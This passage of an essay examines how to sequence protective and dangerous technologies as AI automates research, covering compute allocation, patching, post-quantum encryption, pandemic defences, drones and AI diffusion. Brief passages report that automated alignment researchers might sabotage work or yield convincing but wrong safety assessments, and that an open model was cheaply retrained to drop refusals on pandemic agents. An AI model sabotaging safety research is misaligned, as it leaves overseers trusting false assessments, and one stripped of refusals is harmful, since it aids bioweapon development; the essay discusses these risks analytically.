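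Steering automated research would also require fewer people to agree. Thousands of universities, charities, companies and ministries set the priorities of human research, whereas a small number of companies and governments control most of the computing power ("compute") for advanced AI. In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt expect decisions about compute to increasingly determine progress in each field as AI takes over research.

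Decisions about what automated researchers work on matter most for technologies whose development mainly requires thought. A million extra agents can't shorten the follow-up period in a vaccine trial. In fields where researchers spend most of their time waiting for results, steering means starting the slow experiments early, preferably before automated researchers exist, so that the results are ready for them.

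### How much of a lead can compute buy?

Suppose a company splits a fixed amount of compute between a general programme, which makes useful products but will eventually produce a dangerous capability, and a programme to develop a defence against that capability. In this invented example, the defence takes 24 months with 10% of the compute and the dangerous capability takes 18 months with the other 90%, so the danger arrives six months before the defence.

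If research speed were proportional to compute, doubling the defence's share would cut its time to 12 months and delay the danger to just over 20. The defence would lead by about eight months. Two effects make the real lead smaller:

- More compute also means more duplicated work. With the exponent of 0.75 from MacAskill and Moorhouse's growth model, twice the compute makes research only about 1.7 times faster.
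- The programmes share discoveries. Suppose both spend their first nine months on the same problems, such as simulating molecules better, and use each other's results. That stage then takes nine months however the company divides its compute, and only the later work responds to the split.

The table gives the defence's lead over the danger in months. A minus sign means that the danger comes first.

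| Defence's share of compute | Speed proportional to compute | With duplication | With duplication and shared discoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −6 | −6 | −6 |
| 20% | 8.3 | 5.4 | 0.9 |
| 30% | 15.1 | 11.2 | 4.3 |
| 50% | 27.6 | 20.8 | 9.5 |

Doubling the defence's share still reverses the order, but the lead is now less than a month. An even split gives a lead of nine and a half months, five of which come from delaying the general programme rather than from finishing the defence sooner. A rival that reaches the same danger after 18 months would eliminate those five months. Against that rival, the 20% share gives a lead of only two or three days.

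The first increases in compute help most. With both effects included, going from 10% to 20% brings the defence forward by six months, and going from 20% to 30% brings it forward by only another two. Extra compute therefore speeds up neglected fields the most, and protective AI research has been very neglected. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimated in 2025 that technical research on preventing AI misuse and misalignment made up about 2% of published AI papers and received roughly $100 million a year.

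### Other ways to speed up protective work

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt want to speed up the development of AI tools that would help people foresee dangers, reach agreements and deal with particular threats. Examples include forecasting systems, software that verifies compliance with treaties, automated alignment research and screening for dangerous viruses. These tools need other things besides compute.

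Automated researchers also need data. AI learns quickly when it has many good examples and an automatic way to score its attempts, which is why AlphaGo could improve at the board game Go by playing against itself. Much protective work lacks both. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest collecting records of decision-makers' mistakes, saving researchers' working notes and conversations, and developing tests of how well a negotiation tool performs. Such data could let automated researchers start work in a field as soon as they are capable enough, without waiting for somebody to assemble it.

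Developers can also improve a model's scaffolding, the software that gives it tools and organises its work. The next model may make that effort obsolete, but it can still be worthwhile if the extra ability comes at a critical time.

Barriers to adoption can also delay a technology. A tool may need a better interface, stronger privacy protection or a name that people trust before they will use it, and an agency may have to change its rules before it can buy one. In the invented example, removing a six-month delay in approving the defence would gain as much time as doubling its compute.

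Finally, supporters can try to reserve compute by persuading company leaders and officials in advance that certain protective work should be among the first to get large amounts of automated research. An early promise is easier to get than to enforce. In 2023, OpenAI promised its superintelligence alignment team 20% of the compute the company had secured by then, spread over four years. It dissolved the team ten months later, and Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to that share.

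Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt don't expect outside help to bring an important application forward by decades, because companies will build most of the valuable tools soon after they become feasible. It might speed up the most profitable ones by a few weeks or months, and those that the market neglects by many months or even years.

Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) adds that a lead may not last. Outside funding may replace money that companies would have spent, and better AI may later reproduce years of work with little effort. New methods can also make old work irrelevant, as deep learning did to earlier translation software. Forethought therefore favours work that companies have little reason to do, or that AI will be slow to automate because it involves people or biological experiments.

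### Why a few months could be decisive

When AI is progressing rapidly, models a few months apart can differ greatly in ability. If AI research effort grows 25-fold a year, as MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate, it more than doubles every three months. A protective tool that always uses the latest models could be far better than one that lags by a few months. Forethought also argues that speeding up a protective capability slightly could make it arrive before the dangerous one it addresses, and that this could matter a lot even if the lead soon disappears.

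Suppose a defence is equally likely to arrive at any time from 12 months before the danger to 12 months after it. Bringing the defence forward by three months would then change the order in one case out of eight. If compression narrows the range to three months either way, the same speed-up would change the order in half of cases.

Compression can therefore make the order easier to change, but only if the head start doesn't shrink too. If AI does the work four times faster, a three-month head start shrinks to about three weeks, and the chance of changing the order falls back to one in eight. Compression helps most when the head start comes from removing a delay that AI would not have shortened, such as slow procurement.

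### An attempt to choose a sequence

IFP has tried to turn this reasoning into a list of projects in *The Launch Sequence*, a collection of proposals mostly from August 2025. Ten proposals are about accelerating science and seven are about security. The security projects include detecting unfamiliar pathogens from the genetic material in samples, rewriting widely used software to remove a common class of flaws, and protecting American AI from theft by other governments. IFP looked for important projects that companies are unlikely to take on by themselves and that somebody could finish or fully set up by 2030.

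IFP advises postponing some work. Proving mathematically that all the software in power grids and other critical systems is secure would be enormously expensive today, but better AI could suddenly make it affordable. Until then, IFP suggests measuring AI's progress and fixing government procurement so that agencies can install the new software quickly. This order makes sense because AI will probably make the proofs cheaper long before it makes procurement faster.

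IFP also gives evidence that governments can change the pace of a chosen technology. Operation Warp Speed, the American Covid vaccine programme, helped produce a vaccine in nine months, which IFP puts at more than ten times the normal speed. But the programme had a single goal, a known threat and a public desperate for results, and few of the projects on IFP's list have any of these.

Although the collection's name suggests a sequence, IFP groups the projects by subject, not by the order they must happen in, and says the collection is not a comprehensive plan. In January 2026, IFP asked for more proposals and offered to help the selected projects find funding and leaders. These steps are useful but tiny compared with what AI companies spend on research.

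IFP objects that differential technological development counts only risks and neglects the benefits of progress. It cites a list of medical technologies, including new vaccines for malaria and tuberculosis, that could save about 3.6 million lives a year. The general programme in the invented example probably wouldn't have produced everything on that list, since IFP's complaint is that markets neglect such vaccines. If it would have, a five-month delay would lead to about 1.5 million deaths. Anyone who moves compute from general research to protection should still count what the general research would have achieved.

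### Easy-to-check work could crowd out the rest

Giving a field more compute doesn't ensure progress on its most important problems. Cotton-Barratt's *Three types of automated alignment work*, listed in Forethought's *Our research*, divides alignment work into designing and running experiments (empirical research), using theory and judgement to work out what alignment should aim for and how to achieve it (conceptual research), and making particular AI systems more aligned (direct work).

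Some kinds of alignment research will probably advance faster than others. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is most optimistic about automating research that people can check with experiments or formal proofs. Conceptual research is harder to check, because often people can only evaluate it by thinking about it. If the company in the invented example gave half its compute to alignment, it might get thousands of sound experiments and still not know whether they tested the right thing.

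Carlsmith hopes that a huge amount of automated empirical alignment research would make it safer to automate conceptual research. The plan seems reasonable, but it takes time, and research that makes AI more capable may not have to wait. In a LessWrong discussion of *can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith accepted that capabilities research may be inherently easier to automate than alignment research, and stressed the need for restraint in developing more capable AI. Alignment could then fall further behind even if both kinds of research received equal compute.

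Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, describe a worse possibility. Even if automated researchers don't try to sabotage the work, their mistakes on tasks that people find hard to supervise could add up to a convincing but wrong safety assessment. A company that had put extra compute into this research might then trust the assessment and release a misaligned system. The sensible precaution is to reserve some of the budget, and a lot of expert time, for checking.

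### What will companies pay for?

The physicist Michael Nielsen, whose doubts about differential technological development came up earlier, objects more broadly in *Which Future?* (2026) that any deep understanding of nature can serve both good and bad ends. For example, learning how a virus evades the immune system can help researchers design better gene therapies, but also more dangerous pathogens. A programme that counts as protective because of its aims may still produce dangerous knowledge.

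Nielsen also argues that companies supply safety when customers notice its absence and will pay for it, as with airlines. They tend to supply too little when the harm is slow, hard to see or falls on other people. The market rewards much alignment research, because customers want AI that does what they ask. It rewards protection outside the AI system less, and such protection, which includes safer buildings and monitoring for disease, is also slower and more expensive. Nielsen compares it to fire safety, on which the United States spent more than $300 billion a year as of 2014. People pay for building codes, alarms and fire services instead of trying to make matches that can't start a dangerous fire.

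Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that commercial alignment research can make matters worse. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it to give better ones. Researchers developed it as an alignment technique, but it also made ChatGPT polite enough to become a mass-market product, which helped start the race to build more powerful AI. Nielsen proposes asking whether a piece of work makes AI companies more powerful or builds governance and defences elsewhere in society, and nearly always prefers the second.

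The example shows that an alignment technique can speed up AI, but not by how much. Competitors might have found another way to make chatbots polite within a year. Among the tools that Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt recommend, the objection is strong for alignment research inside AI companies but much weaker for negotiation software, which Forethought expects to have very little effect on AI progress in general. Nielsen also admits to having no full alternative. But the argument is still a reason not to leave the choice of protective research to AI companies, even well-intentioned ones.

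Research on a profitable substitute can make it easier to give up a dangerous technology later. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), Nielsen describes how governments agreed to phase out CFCs, the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer. Du Pont, the largest manufacturer, supported the agreement because it had begun looking for substitutes more than a decade earlier and expected to sell them.

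### Mirror bacteria and steering by restraint

A company or government can also steer automated researchers by telling them what not to work on. Forethought considers this harder than speeding up good work, because it only succeeds if every capable group holds back. Trying to slow other people's work also makes enemies.

The response to mirror bacteria is a hopeful exception. Natural defences might not stop these bacteria, so they could spread unchecked and kill many species. In December 2024, 38 scientists wrote in *Science* that nobody should create them unless strong evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Researchers had been working on some of the basic components out of curiosity, and Nielsen reports that many of them joined the call and publicly abandoned the work.

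The scientists then had to decide which research to forbid. They discussed this at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and one point of dispute was the mirror-image ribosome. This machine would make mirror-image proteins, which could be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. It would also be a big step towards a living mirror bacterium. Banning only the finished organism would still allow most of the steps needed to make it, but banning every step would stop some promising medicine.

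Restraint was unusually easy here. Few people had the necessary skills, the organism was probably at least a decade away, and nobody expected to make money or win a war with it. The scientists who would have done the work were also the people best able to understand the danger. It would be much harder to agree on a similar call for more capable AI, because people expect it to bring enormous profits and military power.

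The history of nuclear weapons gives some hope even in harder cases. As IFP recounts, John F. Kennedy warned in 1960 that 10, 15 or 20 countries might have nuclear weapons by the end of 1964. Only two countries developed them in those years, and four more have since. But keeping the number low took decades of diplomacy, and making a bomb requires uranium or plutonium, which governments can track. Work in biology doesn't depend on any single ingredient that is as easy to control.

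Automated researchers could weaken the restraint on creating mirror bacteria. Today, creating them would take several rare specialists, most of whom know about the danger and could refuse. If AI supplied their knowledge, a less careful group could go ahead without them. AI companies could train their models to refuse. But Nielsen cites a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt that spent a few hundred dollars retraining an open model to give far more help with pandemic agents. Refusals will therefore work best while only a few companies have AI good enough to do the research. That is a good time to turn the scientists' voluntary promise into funding conditions and laws that cover people who never made the promise.

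### Who sets the priorities?

The American government's Genesis Mission shows how large-scale steering might work. According to BISI's *The Genesis Mission and the Future of AI-Enabled Research*, President Trump ordered the programme in November 2025. The Department of Energy leads it, using 17 national laboratories, government supercomputers and computing power from private companies. Its aims range from securing supplies of critical minerals to nuclear fusion and a unified theory of physics, according to The Register's *Trump's Genesis Mission sets 26 lofty AI science challenges*. Overall, it aims to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade.

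So a government can now direct a great deal of AI research to topics it chooses. But the department chose these topics for their benefits to energy, national security and science. Those are normal reasons for funding research, but they don't establish whether one technology should come before another. To use the programme for sequencing, officials would also have to consider which dangerous capabilities each challenge might bring closer, and which defences should exist by the time those capabilities arrive.

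AI companies control much of the remaining compute, and they seldom publish how they divide it among making AI more capable, making it safer, and research in other fields, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has kept a promise to reserve compute. Publishing this breakdown regularly would be an easy first step. The categories would need clear definitions, since a company could otherwise count training its chatbot to be polite as safety research.

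Rivals limit what any one company can do, because customers and investors may leave if its products fall behind. A country may have more freedom. Avi Parrack, in an abstract on Forethought's research page, puts America's AI compute at about nine times China's. With the same exponent of 0.75, nine times the compute makes research about five times as fast. American companies could together move a fifth of their compute to protective work and still have a large advantage. But they currently compete with each other as well as with China, and nobody has the authority to make them all move that compute.

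Such an authority would also have to decide what counts as protective. Nielsen gives the example of geoengineering, or deliberately changing the climate. Some people see it as protection against global warming, while Bostrom has warned against developing forms that would let individuals drastically alter the climate on their own. People are also divided over brain-computer interfaces, which might help people keep up with AI or give companies and governments a way to influence what people think.

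Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's approach partly avoids the problem of authority, because anyone can start collecting data or building a tool without waiting for a worldwide agreement. This works well for detecting pathogens, which hardly anyone opposes, but less well for tools that enforce agreements. Forethought warns that these could help a small group keep power, let people extort others with credible threats, or commit humanity to decisions it later regrets. Developers should get wide agreement on who may use such tools before trying to speed up their arrival.

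## Will defences be ready in time if AI speeds up attack and defence together?

Giving protective research more compute brings forward the day when somebody invents a defence. But factories still have to make the defence and people have to install it, and AI may speed up those steps much less. The exposed interval is the time from when an attack becomes feasible to when a defence against it is in place:

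exposed interval = (time to invent the defence + time to produce it + time to install it) − time until the attack is feasible

If the result is negative, the defence comes first and nobody is exposed.

In a hypothetical example, an attack takes 10 years to develop without AI, while a defence takes 8 years to invent and another 4 to produce and install. People are therefore exposed for 2 years. If AI makes developing the attack and inventing the defence ten times faster, but doesn't speed up production or installation, the attack arrives after 1 year and the defence after 4.8. Exposure nearly doubles, to 3.8 years.

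At the old pace, the defenders finished inventing two years before the attackers and could install half of the defence in that time. If AI makes invention ten times faster, their head start shrinks to about ten weeks. For a speedup of s, exposure lasts 4 − 2/s years, which approaches the full four-year installation time as s grows. This exposure is a state risk, meaning that the total risk grows the longer it lasts. With a hazard of 2% a year, the tenfold speedup raises the chance of a catastrophic attack during the exposed interval from 3.9% to 7.3%.

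| What happens | Attack feasible (year) | Defence in place (year) | Exposure (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 10 | 12 | 2 |
| Invention 10 times faster | 1 | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Also, defenders invent twice as fast again | 1 | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| Instead, installation takes half as long | 1 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Instead, people do three years of installation in advance | 1 | 1.8 | 0.8 |

Once research is fast, speeding it up further gains the defenders only about five months, while starting installation early gains them three years. Starting early is possible only if some of the work can be done before the invention is finished, which is often the case. A health service can buy refrigerators for a vaccine that doesn't exist yet, and a bank can find out which of its machines use old encryption before it has chosen the replacement.

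The calculation also treats a half-installed defence as useless. If danger instead falls in proportion to coverage, the old pace leaves the equivalent of 0.5 years with no protection, and the faster pace leaves 1.8 years, more than three times as much. How much a partial defence helps depends on whether attackers can find the gaps in it.

### What happens when both sides can do more

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, asked who gains when attacker and defender both increase their investment. In their models of ground invasions and of some cyberattacks, growth in investment on both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later. A small defensive force leaves gaps that attackers can concentrate on. Once the force is large enough to close them, further investment by the attacker achieves little. France's Maginot Line illustrates the first stage,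 since it did not cover the Belgian border and Germany exploited that gap when it invaded in 1940.

Their cyberattack model concerns zero-days, software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. If a system has N flaws, and the two sides find A and D of them at random, then

expected number of zero-days = A × (N − D) ÷ N

With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are:

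| Flaws each side finds | Expected zero-days |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

In a program with ten flaws, AI that raises the number each side finds from two to five makes the attacker stronger, but AI that raises it from five to ten leaves the attacker with no zero-days. The point where better AI starts to favour defenders may come sooner if both sides use similar AI, because they will tend to find the same flaws, and a flaw that both have found is not a zero-day. It may come later, or never, if programmers add new flaws faster than defenders find the old ones.

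The model treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, but a computer stays vulnerable until the fix is installed. Suppose both sides find all ten flaws, but only 70% of computers have the fixes. The attacker has no zero-days but can still use all ten flaws against the other 30%. Publishing a fix can even help the attacker, who can study it to work out what the flaw was.

### Software

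Criminals have started using AI to find software flaws. In May 2026, Google reported the first case it had identified of attackers using AI to discover an unknown flaw and trying to exploit it on a large scale (Claims Journal, 2026). The target was a widely used tool for managing computer systems, and defenders stopped the attack before it began. Defenders use AI to find flaws too. It recently helped find serious ones in PHP, a language that runs websites worldwide, and helped the security startup Calif find one in Java.

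The difficulty comes after vulnerabilities are discovered, because patching them can disrupt systems. Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency (NSA) all had outages between 11 and 17 November 2026. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that neither the government nor the companies had evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages. But Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the NSA's outage happened because patching after the PHP alert left some systems unable to restart properly.

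The evidence is weaker for the other outages. Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage and partly blamed a hidden defect in a network fix it had been installing since the summer. *Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington* (McAfee, 2026) mentions a newspaper report that bank executives and the NSA had told members of Congress that fixes for AI-discovered flaws were responsible. That report relied on three anonymous sources.

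Even so, finding flaws faster could plausibly lead to rushed patching. Former security officials told DiMolfetta (2026, *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*) that pressure to fix flaws quickly can increase downtime. Suppose an organisation installs 50 urgent patches a year and each has a 2% chance of causing an outage. It should expect one outage a year. If the number of patches triples, it should expect three, unless it tests each patch for longer, which leaves it exposed to attack in the meantime.

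In the thread that McAfee reports, the journalist Nicole Perlroth wrote that AI had tripled the pace of discovering flaws since last year, and that the average time to exploit one had fallen to minus seven days. Analysts usually count that time from the release of a fix, so a negative number means that attacks tend to begin before the fix is released. If the figure is right, defenders who installed every fix instantly would still be exposed for an average of a week. Defenders would have to find flaws earlier as well as patch them faster.

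Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor quoted by Grantham-Philips and colleagues, thinks AI is currently better at exploiting flaws than at fixing them. That gap may close soon, because AI is quickly getting better at work like writing patches. Old equipment is harder to fix. Geller (2026), in *‘What the hell is going on?’*, expects businesses to struggle to upgrade ageing systems whose designers never planned for today's threats. Some of these machines will have no patch, so their owners will have to replace them.

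### Encryption

Encryption shows that a defence can take a long time to install even after it is ready. The security of RSA, a widely used method for encrypting and signing data, depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers into primes. In November 2026, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, made it cheaper to forge signatures that use old 1,024-bit RSA keys and found a cheaper way to factor those keys. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure.

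Experts already advised against 1,024-bit keys, and two months earlier human researchers had published a practical way to forge signatures made with them (TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key*). Longer keys were invented long ago, so the remaining exposure comes entirely from systems nobody has upgraded. Faster research can only increase that exposure.

A much larger upgrade is now under way, because a powerful enough quantum computer could break RSA at any practical key length. The American standards agency NIST released three replacement standards on 13 August 2024, according to Mondaq's *Migrating from traditional algorithms to post quantum cryptography*. The White House's *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026) gives federal agencies until the end of 2030, more than six years after that release, to remove as much of the quantum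 risk as feasible. A federal pilot project has until the end of 2027 to finish.

Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers* describes results from Google and the startup Oratomic suggesting that quantum computers could threaten two common kinds of encryption sooner than many scientists had predicted. Secrets need protection before such computers exist, because an adversary can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them later. A message sent in late 2030 under either kind of encryption that must stay secret for ten years is safe only if no quantum computer can break that encryption before late 2040.

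AI can also attack the encryption meant to replace today's. In late 2026, Anthropic released four papers with results from an internal version of Claude. One describes new ways for a quantum computer to attack two of NIST's new standards, and the other three support the security of this type of encryption. Martin (2026, *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*) explains that the attack would need far more operations than there are atoms in the universe. But the NSA has since urged an immediate move to the new encryption, and Mowshowitz (2026, *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*) reports that it did so because of other, unpublished findings by OpenAI and Anthropic. Some people consider the alarm overblown, but outsiders can't judge that without seeing the findings.

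It is much better to find such weaknesses before installation than after. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found an attack on HAWK while it was still only a candidate for a new signature standard, so no working system was at risk. Doubling the key size would restore HAWK's security but remove many of the reasons for choosing it. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), argues that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, since cryptographers are still choosing the new ones. In the invented example, a fatal flaw found after installation would require another four years of work, with people exposed throughout.

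### Biology

Some biological defences, such as respirators, air filters and far-UVC lamps, work against many airborne germs, so people can have them in place before they know what the attack is. (Far-UVC is ultraviolet light that kills microbes in the air and seems much safer for skin and eyes than ordinary germicidal ultraviolet.) A vaccine or diagnostic test has to match a particular pathogen, so its final development can begin only after somebody has identified that pathogen.

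Even a vaccine developed very quickly may therefore arrive too late. An outbreak that starts with 100 infections and doubles every five days reaches 100 million infections in about 100 days. Operation Warp Speed took nine months to produce a vaccine, and people then still had to make and give billions of doses. If masks and cleaner air lengthen the doubling time to 15 days, the outbreak takes 300 days to reach the same size, so the first doses could arrive before then. Finding the original outbreak 20 days earlier through wastewater monitoring would also help, because the response would start when there were a sixteenth as many infections.

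Partial protection against an outbreak can help more than its coverage suggests. If each infected person infects 2.5 others, measures that stop just over 60% of transmission end the outbreak. Air filters that stop half of transmission and masks that stop a quarter of the rest bring new infections per case down to 0.94, so the outbreak shrinks. A determined attacker could respond by choosing a more contagious germ or one that doesn't spread through the air. But unlike a hacker, who can search for the one unpatched computer, a germ spreads through whole populations and is not directed at the one building without filters.

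Most of these defences already exist, so installing them early could remove the exposure altogether. IFP expects far-UVC and flexible vaccine platforms to be slow to deploy compared with the worst pandemics. It proposes building up protective equipment and wastewater monitoring when new AI models show signs of danger. IFP calls the time between those first signs and wide availability of the dangerous capability an "adaptation buffer".

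Whether the buffer is long enough depends on production. Suppose a country needs 60 million reusable respirators for people who can't stay at home, and its factories can make 2 million a month. Starting from nothing, they would need 30 months, so a 12-month buffer would be long enough to equip only 40% of them. If the country already had 36 million in storage, the same buffer would be enough. The trigger therefore works well only if much of the stockpile already exists.

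Fitting lamps and filters in buildings is slower than storing respirators, because each building needs its own work and its owner has to agree. Rules can also be slow to put in place. The American guidance on screening DNA orders dates from 2010, and Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) notes that compliance is still voluntary. Evidence is growing that AI helps attackers in biology, so waiting for better technology makes the least sense there.

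### Drones

The main question with drones is cost. Garfinkel and Dafoe describe a scenario in which an attacker sends millions of cheap exploding drones at an aircraft carrier and its escorts. Even a simple swarm could use up the defenders' ammunition for a tiny fraction of the price of a modern warship.

They start from a model of missile defence. If the defender fires the same number of interceptors at each incoming missile, the expected number of hits is

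hits = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

Suppose a ship's defender fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, each interceptor has an 80% chance of destroying its missile, and every surviving missile hits. Then 4% of the missiles get through, or 4 out of 100 and 40 out of 1,000. If ten hits sink the ship, an attack with 100 missiles fails but one with 1,000 succeeds, even though the defender also has ten times as many interceptors. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that adding interceptors could ever close every gap in the defence, because the interceptors would get in one another's way.

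Defensive drones might do better because they can hover around a target, coordinate their movements and deal with several attackers in turn, so a large enough swarm might fill the airspace. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this plausible but far from certain, and guns or other weapons may matter more than defensive swarms.

To illustrate with made-up prices, suppose an attacker spends $10 million on 10,000 drones at $1,000 each. Stopping them with $100,000 missiles that never miss costs $1 billion. Using $2,000 defensive drones that succeed half the time lowers that to about $40 million. But the attacker can choose the target, and protecting 50 possible targets separately costs $2 billion, 200 times as much as the attack. Defenders need far fewer drones if they can move them between targets in time.

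Automated factories would make both attack and defence drones cheaper, and the same production lines could build either, so production needn't delay defence much more than attack. Sensors, command systems and legal authority to shoot down drones over cities would still take time, but governments could put these in place before large swarms exist.

### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has built a political programme around early defence. His *d/acc* (2025) calls for people to speed up technologies that favour defence over attack, and to choose ones that don't concentrate power. ("d/acc" stands for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration.) The second condition separates his idea from Bostrom's differential technological development. A worldwide surveillance system might stop attackers but would be extremely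 dangerous in the wrong hands, while clean air and secure software protect people whoever is in charge.

Buterin illustrates the idea with an imagined pandemic in 2042. Within a day of scientists sequencing the virus, people can update their pocket air testers to detect it, and instructions for making a vaccine are due within weeks. Most people do very little, because filters and ventilation have already reduced transmission. When 60% of people follow basic advice about masks and staying home, the outbreak ends. The quick responses work because the testers, filters and vaccine equipment were in place before the virus appeared.

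Critics in AI safety replied that this might work with fifty years to prepare, but not if human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence arrives three years after that. Buterin found this the most compelling objection. One of his answers is legal liability, including for the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks to cause a catastrophe. Liability would give the owners of laboratories and computer networks a reason to secure them early. It would do little to restrain armed forces, which Buterin considers the most likely source of an AI disaster.

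The other answer is the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. Such a pause shortens the exposed interval only if people keep installing defences while research stops. If a two-year pause begins just after defenders invent their defence, the attack moves from year 1 to year 3 and exposure falls from 3.8 years to 1.8. If the pause begins immediately and also stops defensive research, the attack and the defence are both delayed by two years and exposure stays at 3.8 years, unless people use the time to install something they already have.

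### Do defenders have the advantage?

Optimists can point to *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (Tabarrok, 2023), which argues that new technologies seldom favour attack over defence for long and notes that death rates in conflict show no clear long-run trend. O'Keefe's *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* accepts that this hints at some stability but denies that deaths measure the balance. For example, defending a city against a large nuclear attack is extremely hard, but deterrence has kept deaths down, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Deterrence may not work against a small group that doesn't fear retaliation.

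A better argument is that governments and large companies can spend far more on security than most criminals or terrorists can, and that AI developers can let defenders use a new model before the public. Defenders do have this advantage in software. IFP points out that the AI abilities that automate attacks can also quickly automate defence. A company that makes a web browser can search its code with a new model, fix the flaws it finds and send the fixes to nearly every user within days.

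Giving defenders early access to a new AI model helps less where installation is slow. Three months of early access can eliminate the exposure of a browser that takes a week to update, but a power station that needs a two-year upgrade would still be exposed for 21 months instead of 24. Early access helps least against a new virus, because air filters would still have to be installed in places like schools. Wealth could help there, but only if governments spend it before the attack. Defenders as a group may have plenty of money while the owner of the weakest system, such as a small town's water company, has hardly any.

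## How much choice remains between invention and deployment?

Slow installation is a drawback when the technology is a defence, but with most other technologies it gives people time to decide what to use and in what order.

Suppose that, without AI, a new kind of reactor would be invented now and take 10 years to come into wide use, while a new vaccine would be invented in 20 years and take 3. The reactor would be in wide use in year 10 and the vaccine in year 23. If AI cuts the gap between the two inventions to one year but everything after invention takes as long as before, the vaccine is in wide use by year 4, and the reactor still comes in year 10. When inventions arrive almost together, the deployment lag, meaning the time between a working invention and its use at the scale that matters, mostly determines which comes into use first.

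Societies that can no longer choose the order in which technologies are invented might still choose the order in which to deploy them. That depends on how long the lags between invention and deployment are and who controls them.

### From idea to wide use

| Stage | What has to happen | What can hold it back or hurry it |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Somebody works out how the technology could work | Funding, secrecy |
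| Prototype | Somebody makes one that works | Access to materials and laboratories |
| Production | Factories make many | Equipment, supplies, export controls |
| Approval | A regulator or insurer accepts it | Standards of evidence, licences, queues |
| Wide adoption | People and organisations change how they work | Procurement, liability, price, training |

Not every technology goes through all of these stages. Software needs almost no production, and many products need no approval. A manufacturer can also save time by building its factory while the regulator is still deciding, though this is risky.

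### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the stages after invention will spread AI's effects over decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word does not belittle AI. They argue that a better AI model changes little until somebody builds a useful product with it, people choose the product, and organisations change how they work to make use of it. Each step has its own limits on speed, and better models do not remove the limits on the later steps.

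Where mistakes can do serious harm, safety limits how fast a technology is deployed. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or make an insurance claim. Most still relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. A tool for predicting sepsis shows why caution can be sensible. It did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already diagnosed.

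In other cases, habit and organisation limit the pace of deployment. *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, a summary of the economist Paul David's work, gives the standard example, electrification. In 1899, nearly two decades after the first central power stations opened, only 3% of homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Motors took about forty years to supply half of that power. Owners who only swapped a steam engine for a motor gained little. The large gains came when they redesigned whole factories around production lines, which also meant changing how they hired, trained and managed people.

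Estimates of AI adoption depend on what is counted. One study found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it assisted only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. The study estimated that this use raised labour productivity by 0.125–0.875%, which implies that people achieved about 25% more in an hour of work with AI than in an hour without it. At that rate, using AI for half of all working hours would raise productivity by about 12.5%, which is a large gain but not explosive growth. AI has improved greatly since 2024, so both the share of hours and the gain per hour should be higher now.

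The economy as a whole had not changed much by May 2026. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan's reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, reports that American growth was still about average and unemployment was below 5%. Employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had looked vulnerable to automation. This fits slow diffusion, but it also fits the simpler explanation that AI could not yet do most jobs well enough. The two explanations imply very different outcomes once it can.

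AI researchers have adopted AI much faster. By August 2026, those at the leading companies had largely stopped writing their own code. They build the tools, so they don't have to wait for a product, a salesperson or a regulator. *Lab vs. Life* draws the same contrast between Narayanan and Kapoor's account, in which technology improves through use in the outside world, and *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation. Inventions could therefore accumulate quickly even if hospitals and law firms take decades to change, which would create a backlog of working technologies that hardly anyone uses yet.

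### How the authors' position has developed

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that benefits and risks appear when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, so there are many points at which to intervene. They think this would hold even if AI began improving itself, because a system cannot remove an external limit by redesigning its own software. They concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does achieve recursive self-improvement.

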